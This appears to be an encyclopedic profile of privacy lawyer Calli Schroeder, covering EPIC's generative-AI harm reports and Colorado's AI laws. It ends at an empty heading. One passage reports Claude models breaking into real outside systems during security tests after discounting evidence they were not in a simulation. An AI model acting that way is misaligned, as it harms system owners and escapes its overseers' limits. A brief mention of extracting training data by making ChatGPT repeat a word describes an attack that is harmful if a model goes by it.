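# Calli Schroeder on privacy law and AI governance at the Electronic Privacy Information Center

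## Who Calli Schroeder is and how she works at EPIC

Calli Schroeder is an American privacy lawyer who works on AI regulation at the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a non-profit research and advocacy group in Washington. Her EPIC staff biography, *Calli Schroeder*, lists her as Senior Counsel, director of the AI and Human Rights Program and lead of the Global Privacy Project. She came to AI through privacy law, and her arguments about it usually start with the personal data that goes into a system and the people who never agreed to supply it.

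Schroeder comes from Whitefish, Montana, and earned her undergraduate degree in Peace Studies at Whitworth University. *Calli Schroeder*, a profile from the International Association of Privacy Professionals (IAPP), the professional body for privacy workers in companies and governments, traces her interest in law to a short spell as a wedding singer, which led her to wonder whether she had violated copyright law. According to the profile, she moved from there to technology law and then to privacy. She graduated from the University of Colorado Law School in 2016. She interned for Julie Brill, then a commissioner at the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the consumer protection agency that handles much of US privacy enforcement, and held a Westin research fellowship at the IAPP. She then advised clients on international privacy compliance and security at law firms and compliance companies. An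 author's note from those years lists her specialties as "international data laws, surveillance issues, and general paranoia".

Schroeder joined EPIC in 2021. For some time her title was Global Privacy Counsel, and she followed privacy law abroad, commented on drafts and represented EPIC in international meetings. The TransAtlantic Consumer Dialogue (TACD), a forum of American and European consumer groups, lists her under that title, and she sits on its steering committee. She took on AI policy in addition to this work. *Calli Schroeder*, a profile from Silicon Flatirons, the technology policy center at her old law school, lists her as both Global Privacy Counsel and lead of the AI and Human Rights Project, responsible for EPIC's AI policy from the local level to the international. She now directs that project and still runs EPIC's international program.

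### The legal terms, in one case

One everyday example covers most of the legal vocabulary in her field. A woman applies for a flat, and the landlord pays a screening company for a score. The company has bought her old addresses, court filings, debts and perhaps shopping history from data brokers, which are firms that collect and resell personal information. Software uses this data to calculate a score of 54. The landlord requires 60 and rejects her. She never sees the file, which may contain an eviction case against somebody else with the same name.

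This is automated decision-making, the use of software that scores, ranks or classifies people to make or guide decisions about them. Because the definition includes guiding decisions, it covers a landlord who glances at the score and then decides in person. A decision about housing is also a consequential decision, meaning one about an important matter in a person's life, like a job, credit, health care or education. EPIC describes many such screening and scoring tools as opaque, unaccountable and discriminatory.

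The law can apply at several points. The earliest is data minimization, which lets an organisation collect, use and keep only the personal data it needs for a stated purpose. That rule might allow a record of unpaid rent, but probably not a record of shopping. An impact assessment examines and documents a system's likely effects on people, and here it might reveal the problem with common surnames before any landlord buys a score. A duty of care requires the company to take reasonable steps to prevent a named harm, such as discrimination against applicants.

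The landlord might accept her after all but set her rent above the neighbour's because her data suggests she will pay it. This is surveillance pricing, which means using someone's personal data to set the price they are charged. Surveillance wage-setting uses personal data to set a person's pay in the same way. If the landlord has a chatbot summarise her file, that involves generative AI, meaning systems that produce text, images, audio or video on request. In the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the bloc's main privacy law since May 2018, would govern every step from broker to landlord. In the United States, her protection depends far more on the state she lives in, and a federal law can override the state's, which lawyers call preemption.

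The woman can sue by herself only if the law gives her a private right of action. Otherwise she must rely on a public authority to take up the matter. Even with that right, she may not get a hearing. In *Intangible Privacy Harms Post-Spokeo*, an article from her time as a Westin fellow, Schroeder explained what a plaintiff must show under the Supreme Court's 2016 ruling in Spokeo v. Robins. The injury must affect her personally and be concrete, though it may be intangible. To decide whether an intangible harm is concrete, a court considers whether it resembles a harm that has traditionally been a ground for suing, and whether Congress has identified it as one.

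Schroeder compared two early rulings. In one, a woman who had received telemarketing calls on a number in the National Do Not Call Registry could sue, because the court likened the calls to long-recognized wrongs such as intrusion upon seclusion and trespass to property. In the other, a man whose debt collector had left legally required information out of its letters could not sue, because the missing information concerned his right to dispute the debt and he had shown no sign of wanting to dispute it. In the cases Schroeder collected, courts let plaintiffs sue more often than not. She warned that this count might overstate plaintiffs' success, because many weak cases had ended before a judge considered whether the plaintiff could sue.

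The warning was sound. In 2021 the Supreme Court returned to the subject in TransUnion v. Ramirez, a case about credit files that falsely flagged people as possible terrorists. It held that people whose files had not been sent to a third party could not sue for damages in federal court. Solove and Citron (2021) argue in *Standing and Privacy Harms* that the Court has essentially nullified private rights of action as a way to enforce many privacy laws. State courts do not have the same restrictions, so a right to sue under state law has become more valuable.

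### Two articles behind her view of AI

She has published on the privacy risks of extended reality (virtual and augmented reality devices), how the GDPR applies to sponsors of clinical trials outside Europe, research ethics, and the powers of the FTC. The articles on research ethics and the FTC are the most useful for understanding her later work, though neither is about AI.

Schroeder (2016), in *Why Can't We Be Friends?*, a student note for the Colorado Technology Law Journal, discussed an experiment that Facebook ran on its users for a week in January 2012. Facebook split 689,003 people who used the site in English into four groups, without telling them they were in an experiment. For one group, a filter removed posts with words such as "hate" or "sad" from the News Feed, the stream of posts that users usually see first. For another, it removed posts with positive words. The other two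 groups served as controls. Facebook then recorded how positive or negative the users' own posts were. Users became slightly sadder when their friends' updates were more negative and slightly happier when the updates were more cheerful.

Schroeder was troubled by the gap between the rules for federally funded researchers and those for private companies. Under the Common Rule, federally funded researchers in the United States must have an institutional review board (IRB) approve experiments on people in advance, and must get informed consent from subjects. A private company can ignore the rule. In this case, university researchers helped to design the study and analysed the results, while Facebook altered the feeds. Cornell University's board concluded that it had nothing to review because the university's professor had seen only results and no data on individuals. Schroeder called this division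 of labour "IRB laundering".

Facebook's defenders replied that users had agreed to "research" in the terms of service. Schroeder pointed out that Facebook added the word four months after the experiment. She said that even if it had been there earlier, it would have made no difference, because informed consent has to be specific to the study and nobody can give it in advance for every use a company may later think of. Her second argument also applies to AI, where developers train models on text and pictures that people posted for other reasons.

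Schroeder wanted three standards for all research on people, whoever conducts it: some outside oversight, a specific and legitimate stated purpose, and as much informed consent as possible. The first resembles an impact assessment with an outside reader, and the second resembles data minimization. The third is less strict, and probably has to be, because users who knew about the filter would have behaved differently. Michelle Meyer, a scholar of law and bioethics whom Schroeder cites, had argued in 2014 that a review board could legitimately have approved the Facebook experiment. If so, universal review might have changed little in this case. Schroeder's better argument is that the users should have decided for themselves whether to bear the risk, and it doesn't depend on what a board would have decided.

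Three years later she turned from consent to harm in *Unpacking Unfairness* (Keegan and Schroeder, 2019), written with Cobun Keegan, another former Westin fellow. The article examines the section of the FTC Act that forbids "unfair or deceptive acts or practices". In privacy cases, deception mostly means that a company broke its own privacy promises or obscured what it was doing. Unfairness has a stricter test, which Congress wrote into the statute in 1994. The practice must cause, or be likely to cause, substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh. The FTC had relied more on deception. Keegan and Schroeder found at least 28 privacy cases in two decades in which the agency had alleged unfairness, and it had alleged unfairness alone in only 12 of them.

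They thought this was a mistake, and the case of Nomi Technologies shows why. Nomi sold equipment that tracked individual shoppers as they moved around a store. The FTC charged it with deception over a privacy policy that few if any shoppers had read, so the commissioners argued about whether an online statement was material and hardly discussed whether secret tracking in shops does more harm than good. The FTC also can't easily bring a deception charge against a company that makes no promises.

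Keegan and Schroeder's opposite example was Aaron's, a chain that rents out computers. Several of its franchisees had installed software that could log keystrokes, capture the screen and switch on the webcam, and in this case the FTC alleged only unfairness. Applying the unfairness test, Keegan and Schroeder reasoned that spying on people at home is a substantial injury even if nobody passes the data on. The software had few benefits. Location tracking might help to recover a computer from a customer who had stopped paying, but that did not justify photographing anyone. Customers could not avoid the harm, since many did not know about the software and none could remove it.

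The two used such cases to identify three factors that make a privacy injury serious: the nature of the data, including its sensitivity and quantity; how a company uses it; and how far the practice departs from what people expect. They also urged the FTC to acknowledge that personal data has value in itself, so that an injury can exist even if the company sold nothing. The case of the woman with the score of 54 would be strong on all these points. She had no dealings with the screening company, which promised her nothing and so could not easily have deceived her. They also asked the FTC to publish its weighing of costs and benefits, partly so that businesses can predict the outcome. Some unpopular practices would presumably survive that weighing.

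The law has since moved somewhat in their direction. Wang (2024) reports that the FTC has begun to use its section 5 powers against data brokers. In the FTC's suit against one broker, Kochava, a court accepted that an invasion of privacy may itself be a substantial injury. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, objected in *Redefining Privacy Harms Would Unleash a Flood of Litigation* (2024) that the agency would no longer need to show any further harm, such as stalking or the loss of a job. This does loosen the first part of the test, but the FTC must still meet the other two parts, which remain in the statute.

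### What EPIC can do

The student note, written years before Schroeder worked at EPIC, mentions that EPIC had filed a complaint with the FTC over the Facebook experiment. Complaints are one of its tools. An archived EPIC home page, *Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*, lists policy research, litigation, public education, publications, advocacy and amicus briefs, which are written arguments submitted to a court by someone outside the case. EPIC is funded by foundation grants, individual donations and, at times, money from class-action settlements that courts direct to non-profit groups. It has no public authority, so it relies on those who do to achieve its aims.

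A report has no legal force. It can collect cases and name problems, as EPIC's "Generating Harms" reports do for generative AI, and it succeeds if legislators, officials or journalists use the material. A regulatory comment goes to a public body that has asked for views. When an American agency makes a binding rule, it must respond to significant comments, and a court may strike down the rule if it doesn't. A comment on a general request for information puts much less pressure on the agency. EPIC sent a comment of this kind to the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy in October 2025, asking it to withdraw the inquiry. Foreign regulators, who often receive Schroeder's international work, follow their own procedures.

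Legislative testimony is the part of this work closest to a decision. The witness speaks for a few minutes to a committee that is considering a bill and can ask questions, amend the text or vote it down. Schroeder testified in Colorado in March 2026 on a bill about surveillance pricing and wages.

### Whose words they are

Much of this output carries EPIC's name, and it is easy to credit Schroeder with too much of it. EPIC's *Posts by Calli Schroeder* page mixes news items, formal comments, statements and signed essays, and at least one of the essays is by someone else. "Scraping for Me, Not for Thee" (February 2025), about AI companies that collect data from the web, has Justin Sherman's byline. Subject matter doesn't reliably identify her work either, because other EPIC staff also work on AI and privacy. Law fellow Mayu Tobin-Miyaji wrote the report *Assessing the Assessments* and has testified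 on state surveillance pricing bills, according to EPIC's *Mayu Tobin-Miyaji* page. EPIC's staff list has other senior lawyers in charge of consumer privacy, platform governance and surveillance oversight, all of which touch on AI.

The byline usually shows whether a statement is Schroeder's own or EPIC's. Articles under her name alone and remarks that EPIC quotes from her are her own statements. Her testimony is hers in the sense that she gave it and answered for it, but she spoke for EPIC. *Unpacking Unfairness* is as much Keegan's work as hers. Comments to regulators and unsigned updates state EPIC's position, whoever drafted them. Silicon Flatirons credits her with drafting and submitting regulatory comments, so she probably worked on some of these, but that doesn't show that she wrote any particular sentence.

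In April 2026, EPIC and other American civil society groups called on EU leaders to defend digital rights. The appeal is a joint text and the announcement is EPIC's, but EPIC attributes the sentence in the announcement that begins "Privacy is a fundamental human right" to Schroeder by name.

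## The harms she attributes to generative AI

Schroeder's fullest account of how generative AI harms people is in two reports she co-wrote, which EPIC published in May 2023 and May 2024.

### The first report

By the spring of 2023, six months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, companies were rushing to add similar tools to their products. *Generative AI's Impact & Paths Forward* (Fergusson, Fitzgerald and colleagues, 2023) lists the harms of these tools. The report credits Schroeder as one of eight contributors and one of four editors. Ben Winters, who then led EPIC's AI and Human Rights Project, signed the introduction. The chapters have no bylines, so Schroeder's share of the text is unknown.

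The main chapters cover scams and false information, harassment and impersonation, data collection, data security, intellectual property, climate, labour and market power. Shorter pieces deal with discrimination, product liability and Section 230, the US law that often protects internet companies from liability for what other people post. A typical chapter explains a problem, sorts the harms by type, lists incidents from the news and proposes "interventions".

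EPIC's list of nine types of harm combines two earlier schemes. Citron and Solove, the law professors who criticised the Supreme Court's rulings on privacy suits, had divided privacy harms into physical, economic, reputational and psychological harms, and harms to autonomy, equality and relationships. Joy Buolamwini, a computer scientist who studies bias in face analysis, had made a list for algorithms, which adds lost opportunities and social stigma. Harm to autonomy is the broadest type because it includes failing to tell people something they need to know to make a choice. Under this scheme, a woman whose photographs train an image generator without her knowledge has been harmed even if nothing else happens to her, though American courts are least willing to accept this kind of harm.

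In *Responsible Release and Accountability for Generative AI Systems*, Hendrix (2023) interviewed Schroeder and Winters about the report for the news site Tech Policy Press. Schroeder told him that fixed categories gave people something concrete to point to, so they would be arguing about the same thing. The categories help with that, but they don't measure anything. One fake video can appear under six types, and a long list of harms can make a problem look larger than it is.

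### A journalist and a song

In April 2018 Rana Ayyub, an investigative journalist in India, heard from a government source that a sex video of her was going viral. Someone had put her face into a pornographic film to make a deepfake, a realistic fake recording made with machine learning. People who wanted to discredit her work used it to humiliate her. Others leaked her address and phone number, and she received death and rape threats.

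Fergusson and colleagues used the case to show how American law might fail someone like her. A victim first has to find an anonymous creator. Many laws on non-consensual pornography also require an intent to harm, which someone who made the video for his own amusement may not have had. Some privacy claims depend on private facts, but a deepfake can be made from public photographs. A public figure who sues for defamation must also show that the publisher knew the material was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was.

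The 2023 report recommended lowering the intent requirement, and Congress has since partly done so. The Take It Down Act of May 2025 makes it a crime to publish an intimate deepfake of an adult without consent if the publisher meant to cause harm or the publication caused it. Platforms must remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request, which helps victims who can't identify the creator.

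The other case is a song, an AI-generated "collaboration" between the musicians Drake and the Weeknd that appeared on Spotify, Apple Music and other services in 2023. Within days it had enough listeners to enter the charts. Universal Music Group made copyright claims, and the services removed it. But copyright protects particular works and recordings, and generally not a voice or a style. The report therefore raised the question of what protection a singer has against a clone, and suggested that developers should need a creator's permission before a tool imitates that person's style. Tennessee gave people a legal right in their own voice in March 2024.

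Drake had a record company to act for him, and some courts treat the right to control one's likeness mainly as a celebrity's commercial interest. A private person whose face has no market value may have a weaker claim, even when the injury is far worse.

Neither case shows that the new tools made such harm more common. Ayyub's happened more than four years before ChatGPT, and Winters wrote in the introduction that the harms of generative AI are not new. The report argues for an increase on the grounds that deepfakes now take less effort to make. The makers of early deepfakes had to build and train a model, whereas later services needed only a few images or a line of text. That is a good reason to expect more deepfakes, but it doesn't show how many more.

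### Her own emphasis

In the interview, Schroeder talked most about companies' demand for data. She told Hendrix that technology companies believe "more data equals better, data equals money", and that AI developers also believe a larger training set makes a system seem more accurate and intelligent. Together, these beliefs make it normal to collect everything. She described the danger of combining facts. A visit to a place with an abortion clinic and a search about medical leave may each reveal little, but together they suggest that someone is considering an abortion.

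Schroeder thought the fear that AI would put all lawyers out of work was "overblown". She worried more that employers would trust AI too much and discover its failings only after eliminating jobs.

Schroeder compared the excitement over generative AI to the earlier enthusiasm for blockchain, so her first recommendation was that organisations ask whether generative AI is the best tool for the task before adopting it. Her second was that they map their data, so that they know what is in the training set, how new material gets in and where the output goes. She also wanted audits and impact assessments that make companies prove their claims about accuracy and bias. Winters instead prioritised a federal law against deceiving voters, a data minimization rule and published figures on environmental impact.

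### The sequel and its remedies

Schroeder had a more visible part in the second report. *Generating Harms* (Fergusson, Geoghegan and colleagues, May 2024) lists her as one of four contributors and one of six editors, and she signed the introduction. In it, she wrote that the industry had tried to turn the discussion towards "hypothetical future existential risks", but that public conversation had moved to the people the systems were already harming. She argued that talking about actual injuries makes people ask why unproven technology is in sensitive areas of life at all, and pushes companies and authorities to respond.

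The sequel adds four areas of harm: elections, privacy, "data degradation" and content licensing. On elections, it describes robocalls that imitated President Biden's voice to tell New Hampshire voters to skip the 2024 primary, and fake audio of a Slovak party leader discussing how to rig a vote. The audio was released just before an election that his party lost, though the loss doesn't show that the recording changed the result. The report has stronger evidence that politicians now dismiss genuine recordings as AI fakes.

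Data degradation means the spread of poor synthetic material across the internet, which developers may then collect and use to train new models. The 2024 paper predicted that models trained on such data without checks would deteriorate until they were useless. It also said that output might instead become so good that people could no longer recognise it as synthetic. The leading models have since followed the second path and are far more capable than they were in 2024.

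In 2023 EPIC suggested making developers license the works they train on. It revised that advice in a 2024 chapter on licensing, noting that exclusive licences could shut out smaller developers and that the money might never reach the people who made the material. Reddit had licensed its users' posts to Google for $60 million, but the users had no say and received nothing. EPIC also worried that developers would use licences and settlements to avoid a court ruling on whether copyright law allows training at all.

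Something close to this happened in Bartz v. Anthropic. In June 2025 a federal judge held that training on lawfully purchased books was fair use, a permitted exception to copyright, but that keeping a library of pirated copies was not. Anthropic then agreed to pay authors $1.5 billion, and the case ended without an appeals court ruling.

The last chapter of the sequel reviews what authorities had done by May 2024. The Federal Communications Commission had ruled that AI-generated voices in robocalls were illegal under existing law. The FTC had finalized a rule against impersonating businesses and government and had opened an inquiry into five companies in generative AI. Congress had passed no general law on AI or privacy. The first report had recommended that Congress pass the American Data Privacy and Protection Act, which had already expired with the previous Congress. The sequel instead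 recommended a comprehensive privacy law without naming a specific bill.

The 2024 paper also praised President Biden's executive order on AI, which set rules for federal agencies and required some developers to share the results of safety tests. It warned that a later administration could overturn the order, and President Trump revoked it on his first day back in office in January 2025. The paper also called for developers to disclose their training data, and a 2024 California law requires them to publish a summary of it.

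### One harm, from collection to injury

The reports spread their remedies over many chapters, and following one harm from start to finish makes it easier to see what each remedy would do. Suppose a potter puts her home address on her website so customers can collect their orders. Later a former partner begins to stalk her, and she deletes the address.

By then a scraper, a program that copies web pages in bulk, has already copied the page, and the copy remains after she deletes the original. Most American privacy laws exempt publicly available information, partly out of concern for free speech. Website owners can ask for their pages not to be scraped, but a determined person can get past the usual barriers. Data minimization would help here because she published the address for customers, not for a model developer.

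Next the developer prepares the training set. It may filter out addresses, but Fergusson and colleagues found no meaningful oversight to ensure that it does. They proposed regular curation, limited and disclosed data sets, and independent audits. Schroeder's data mapping also applies at this stage, since a company that doesn't know what it has collected can't find the potter's address. Removal is much harder after training because the model may have absorbed the address into its parameters, the numbers that determine its output, and nobody can delete it as they would a line in a file.

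The model will probably never repeat the address in ordinary use, but it might if someone manipulates it. The sequel describes how researchers told ChatGPT to repeat a single word forever and obtained some of its training data, including an email address and a phone number. Developers can filter outputs and train models to resist manipulation, but the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the US agency for technical standards, has warned that such defences don't stop every attack.

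If the former partner gets the address and goes to her house, she can sue. The 2023 report argues that Section 230 should not block a claim that a developer broke its own duties in handling personal data, and it suggests product liability as another route. She would still have to prove that he got the address from the model, when he might have bought it from a data broker. Even if she won damages, he would still know where she lives, so the remedies at the collection and training stages would help her more.

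The reports document the first three steps, but none of the incidents in their privacy chapters involves a stalker who found a victim through a chatbot. That last step is a reasonable prediction, though the reports list it much as they list the other harms.

### Police reports and customer data

In 2025 KIRO Newsradio asked Schroeder about a Seattle police officer accused of using AI on internal reports, including use-of-force reports. In KIRO 7's *Seattle’s OPA urges SPD to create policy*, which spells her name "Callie Shroeder", she said that police reports have to be accurate and AI is not reliably so. She also said that officers should record their memories immediately, because memory has more time to drift if software writes the report and an officer reviews it later.

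Some local evidence supports the first objection. According to GeekWire, prosecutors in King County, which includes Seattle, refused in 2024 to accept reports produced with AI after seeing an otherwise excellent one that mentioned an officer who was not at the scene. The second objection fits this officer less well. He said he had used AI for grammar and tone and had typed in the changes himself, and investigators found he had written his own drafts. The Seattle Office of Police Accountability (2025) did not find enough evidence of a violation and noted that the department's manual had no guidance on AI.

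Her point about memory applies better to products such as Draft One, which writes a first version for the officer. The appeal of these products is speed. In Fort Collins, Colorado, reports took an average of eight minutes with Draft One and 23 without it, according to KQED's *How Artificial Intelligence Is Changing the Reports Police Write*. The Seattle office's letter cites a New Hampshire study that found no time saved. If the saving is uncertain, departments have less reason to accept even a small risk of error.

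On 24 November 2026 TIME quoted her, as "Callie Schroeder", in an article on what companies know about their customers. In the passage that EPIC reproduces, she says that processing so much data used to take much labour and time, and that AI removes those limits. This extends her 2023 point about combining facts. A shop may have held years of purchase records that nobody had time to study, which gave customers some protection. Removing those limits also makes surveillance pricing practical. She does not say in the passage how many companies now use their records this way.

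### What the cases can prove

The news stories cited in both reports can show that a harm occurs, but not how often. The first report cites 2.8 million consumer fraud reports in 2021, but that figure predates ChatGPT and doesn't measure AI's share. The sequel acknowledges that the scale of the problem is "impossible to quantify", partly because nobody has to label synthetic content.

A few of the examples do come with a denominator. The technology site CNET corrected 41 of 77 articles written with an AI tool, which gives an error rate, though only for one publisher and an early tool. Researchers asked Google's Bard chatbot to reproduce 100 conspiracy theories, and it produced 78 of them without context or a warning. That measures how readily Bard complied, not how often people asked. In a 2021 study, phishing emails written by GPT-3 worked better than ones written by people. This study is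 more useful to EPIC's case because it compares AI with what came before.

This weakness matters less for some remedies than others. A legislator can forbid the kind of injury Ayyub suffered without knowing how many people have suffered it. A rule that restricts the data for every model has larger drawbacks, so the case for it depends more on how common and serious the harms are.

### Present and future harms

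EPIC also uses its cases to argue that present harms deserve more attention than hypothetical ones. EPIC's *Generative AI Potential Benefits are Overshadowed by Actual Harms* (2024), the press release for the sequel, says that discussions of harm often concern "hypothetical future harms that evoke science fiction". The statement is unsigned, but it agrees with Schroeder's introduction. The Consumer Federation of America's *Kitchen Table AI Policy* likewise asks policymakers to concentrate on the damage AI companies are doing now. Winters told Hendrix that talk of distant dangers had drawn Congress towards new agencies and licensing schemes, when rules that privacy advocates had wanted for over a decade could already help.

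People who study severe risks reply that some harms would be too large or too permanent to wait for. A method that starts from documented victims will always be too late to prevent such harms. In *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, which appeared in Science five days after EPIC's press release, Bengio, Hinton and colleagues accepted that present harms matter but argued that governments must prepare for the largest risks before they materialize.

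Events in 2026 have made the description "science fiction" harder to defend. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, September 2026) reported four cases in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during security tests. The models had been told that they were in a simulation, and Anthropic concluded that they had discounted evidence to the contrary. These incidents were limited and far from catastrophic. In October 2026, METR, an independent evaluator, judged that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned Anthropic models had been low as of July, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough. That reason offers little reassurance while capabilities are rising quickly.

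EPIC also considers future harms. In the first report, which covers "documented and anticipated harms", EPIC predicted that chatbots would soon help novice hackers write malicious software. The prediction was worth making in 2023, when there were still few victims. In November 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported a marked rise in attacks using AI tools.

In the press release, Schroeder says that if generative AI "cannot be deployed safely, then it should not be deployed at all". This standard applies to a model that breaks into computers as well as to one that leaks an address. The unfairness test that she and Keegan studied in 2019 also covers injuries that are likely but have not yet happened.

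## Colorado's AI laws and the federal push against state rules

Colorado passed the first comprehensive state law on AI in 2024 and replaced it two years later, before its requirements had taken effect. The law covered decisions like the one the tenant with the score of 54 faced. Schroeder testified to the state legislature against a bill to repeal the law in August 2025, and in favour of a bill on surveillance pricing and wages in March 2026.

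### What the 2024 act required

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024), usually called the Colorado AI Act, divided responsibility between developers, who build or substantially modify an AI system, and deployers, who use it, such as an employer that buys screening software. The act covered systems that made a consequential decision or were a "substantial factor" in one. Developers and deployers both had a duty of care to protect people from known or reasonably foreseeable risks of "algorithmic discrimination", meaning unlawful treatment or effects that disadvantage people because of a trait such as race, age or disability.

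The act also required a developer to tell deployers what type of data it had used for training, how it had evaluated the system for discrimination and what limitations it knew of. A deployer had to run a risk management programme, assess each system's impact every year and after any substantial change, and report any discrimination it discovered to the attorney general within 90 days. A company that complied with the act was presumed to have taken reasonable care, though the attorney general could try to prove otherwise.

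Before a decision, the deployer had to tell people that it was using the system. If the decision went against them, it had to give the main reasons, let them correct wrong data and offer an appeal, with human review where technically feasible. Deployers with fewer than 50 full-time employees were exempt from the risk programme and the assessments under certain conditions, but they still had to give people notice, reasons and an appeal. Only the attorney general could enforce the act.

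Governor Jared Polis signed Colorado's AI law with reservations, and businesses called it complex and burdensome. Attorney General Phil Weiser, who would have had to enforce it, also criticized it. In *Attorney General Phil Weiser Testimony on Senate Bill 25-318*, Weiser (2025) told a Senate committee that impact assessments could be costly and that many deployers were unprepared for them. He thought developers should do the assessments because they create products for expected uses, and he wanted startups to be exempt. He suggested that deployers might at first only have to disclose that they used AI. He also warned of "a massive enforcement challenge" for his department and recommended a year's delay.

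Weiser had a point about small organisations that buy a finished product. But a developer can't assess everything in advance, because the employer chooses the cut-off score and knows who applies. The cut-off and the applicant pool both affect whether a tool rejects one group more often than another.

### The special session of August 2025

Polis called a special session in August 2025, partly to make legislators reconsider the act, which was due to take effect in February 2026. The Colorado General Assembly's *House Bill 25B-1008* would have repealed the act and, from 2027, required companies to disclose in certain circumstances that a person was dealing with an AI system. The bill also confirmed that consumer protection and anti-discrimination law applied to AI. Colorado Politics' *New AI bill in Colorado would mandate disclosure of ‘non-human’ nature* (2025) described the 2027 date as giving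 the sponsors and others time to work out the state's rules.

Schroeder testified against HB 25B-1008 in the House. Her colleague Kara Williams, then a law fellow at EPIC, testified in the Senate for a rival bill, SB 25B-004. EPIC (2025) reported both appearances but quoted neither witness. EPIC itself argued that HB 25B-1008 would remove the act's protections and merely repeat existing law, which already barred businesses from using AI to discriminate and from lying to customers about using it.

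EPIC's claim was mostly right but overstated. A duty to disclose AI goes further than a ban on lying about it. The bill would also have let people complain to the state's civil rights division about a developer whose system discriminated against them. Still, rejected applicants would have had no right to learn why they were rejected.

The rival bill came from Robert Rodriguez, the Senate majority leader and a sponsor of the 2024 act. His first version, the Colorado General Assembly's *Concerning Measures Effective No Later Than June 30, 2026, to Increase Transparency*, also dropped the duty of care and the deployer's impact assessment. It kept notice, explanation, access to data and correction, which EPIC called the most important individual rights, and it made developers and deployers jointly liable when use of a system led to a violation of the law. EPIC was therefore supporting a much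 narrower law than the 2024 act. It said public interest and labour groups had negotiated the bill with Colorado schools, hospitals, banks and small businesses.

Neither replacement passed. FastDemocracy's *Concerning consumer protections in interactions with artificial intelligence systems* (2025) lists a postponement before its final House vote on 25 August as the repeal bill's last action. Legislators reduced Rodriguez's bill to a change of start date, and Plural Policy's *SB 25B-004* (2025) records that Polis signed it on 28 August. The 2024 act would now start on 30 June 2026, with its contents unchanged.

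### The 2026 replacement

Colorado's 2024 AI law never took effect. On 14 May 2026, Governor Polis signed its replacement, SB 26-189, which takes effect on 1 January 2027. In CBS News' *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law* (2026), Rodriguez calls his earlier law "pretty aggressive" and says he was perhaps a little ahead of his time.

The new law removes the duty of care, risk management programmes, deployers' impact assessments and reports to the attorney general. EPIC's *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026) calls these important safety and testing requirements. The law still requires notice and an explanation, and it lets people correct their data and ask for human review. EPIC also complains that many of the organisations likely to use these systems are exempt. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed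 and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026), the law largely exempts health providers and insurers covered by federal health privacy law, and generally treats insurers as compliant if they follow a separate state law on algorithms.

The attorney general remains the only enforcer. Until 2030, he must give a company 60 days to fix a violation if he thinks a fix is possible, unless the company acted knowingly or repeatedly. Unlike the old law, the new one also protects people from other states who apply for opportunities in Colorado.

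### A rejected applicant under four texts

Suppose a man in Denver applies to a warehouse company with 200 employees. The company's software combines his application with a work history from a data broker and gives him 61 points. The company interviews only people with 70 or more, so it rejects him by email. The broker had wrongly recorded that his last employer dismissed him.

| The applicant's position | 2024 act | HB 25B-1008 as introduced | SB 25B-004 as introduced | 2026 law |
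|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notice before the decision | Yes | Only if he interacts with the AI system | Yes, with the product's name and version | Yes, but a prominent public notice is enough |
| Explanation afterwards | Main reasons, the system's contribution, and the type and source of data | None | Up to 20 characteristics that most influenced the score | The decision and the software's role in it |
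| Correction of wrong data | Yes | No | Yes | Yes, but not of the score |
| Human review | Yes, if technically feasible | No | No | Yes, if commercially reasonable |
| Employer's impact assessment | Every year | No | No | No |
| Right to sue under the AI law itself | No | No | No | No |

HB 25B-1008 would not have revealed the error. He never exchanged messages with the software, so the company would not even have had to tell him about it. Under SB 25B-004, he could have found the false dismissal on the list and corrected it, but the company would not have had to reconsider him.

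The 2024 act and the 2026 law both give him a way to contest the decision. Under the newer law, the company must explain the decision within 30 days. He can then correct the work history and ask for a trained reviewer with the authority to overrule the result. The reviewer must consider the available evidence and may not simply defer to the score. The company can refuse if a review is not commercially reasonable, so an employer with thousands of applicants could turn down many requests.

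The larger loss is to people who never complain. The 2024 act required the company to look for patterns across all its applicants, such as whether the software marked down older people. An individual can't see such a pattern in his own file, and correcting his record doesn't help the next person. If he suspects discrimination, he can still use the state's ordinary anti-discrimination law.

### Rules still in draft

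Much now depends on the rules that the attorney general must adopt before the law takes effect. On 13 July 2026, before he drafted them, EPIC (2026), the Consumer Federation of America and the children's advocacy group Fairplay submitted joint comments. They asked for a broader definition of a consequential decision, clearer guidance on notices and data disclosure, and tight limits on a company's right to fix violations before the state acts. They also asked him to require risk assessments before deployment. This requirement would restore part of what the legislature had just removed, and a court might well find that it exceeds his power to implement the law.

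The first draft of the Colorado Attorney General's rules is dated 11 August, according to the office's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking* page. According to the law blog Byte Back (2026), the draft set detailed standards for when AI "materially influences" a decision, which is the test for whether the law applies. The office revised the draft on 6 October and held a hearing on 26 October.

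Business groups objected to much of the revision. Crenshaw (2026), in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, wrote for the US Chamber of Commerce that the draft confused correlation with causation. The draft presumes that a score influenced a decision if the decision-maker reviewed the score and the outcome was consistent with it. This presumption would cover a manager who rejected the warehouse applicant for independent reasons. Crenshaw is right that agreement alone doesn't prove influence. But the employer can rebut the presumption with evidence, while the applicant has no practical way to find out what the manager was thinking.

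The draft would also make the company give the warehouse applicant his score if he asks, and name the data broker. The Chamber would rather have companies disclose categories, because a score might help people reverse-engineer a model and because companies can't always trace where their vendors got the data. The concern about reverse-engineering is reasonable for fraud detection. But "a consumer reporting agency" is much less useful to the applicant than a name, since he needs to correct the error at its source before he applies elsewhere.

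The Chamber expected the final rules shortly before 1 January, which would leave companies little time to prepare. It asked for at least 12 months between the final rules and the start of the duties. Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window* reports similar requests from technology and banking groups at the hearing. Weiser's office had offered only to focus on "egregious and intentional violations" at first.

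EPIC and its partners thought the draft was too weak. Williams, by then counsel at EPIC, testified that many of the rules would let deployers "continue to avoid responsibility" for harm, as EPIC reported on 28 October.

### Surveillance pricing and wages

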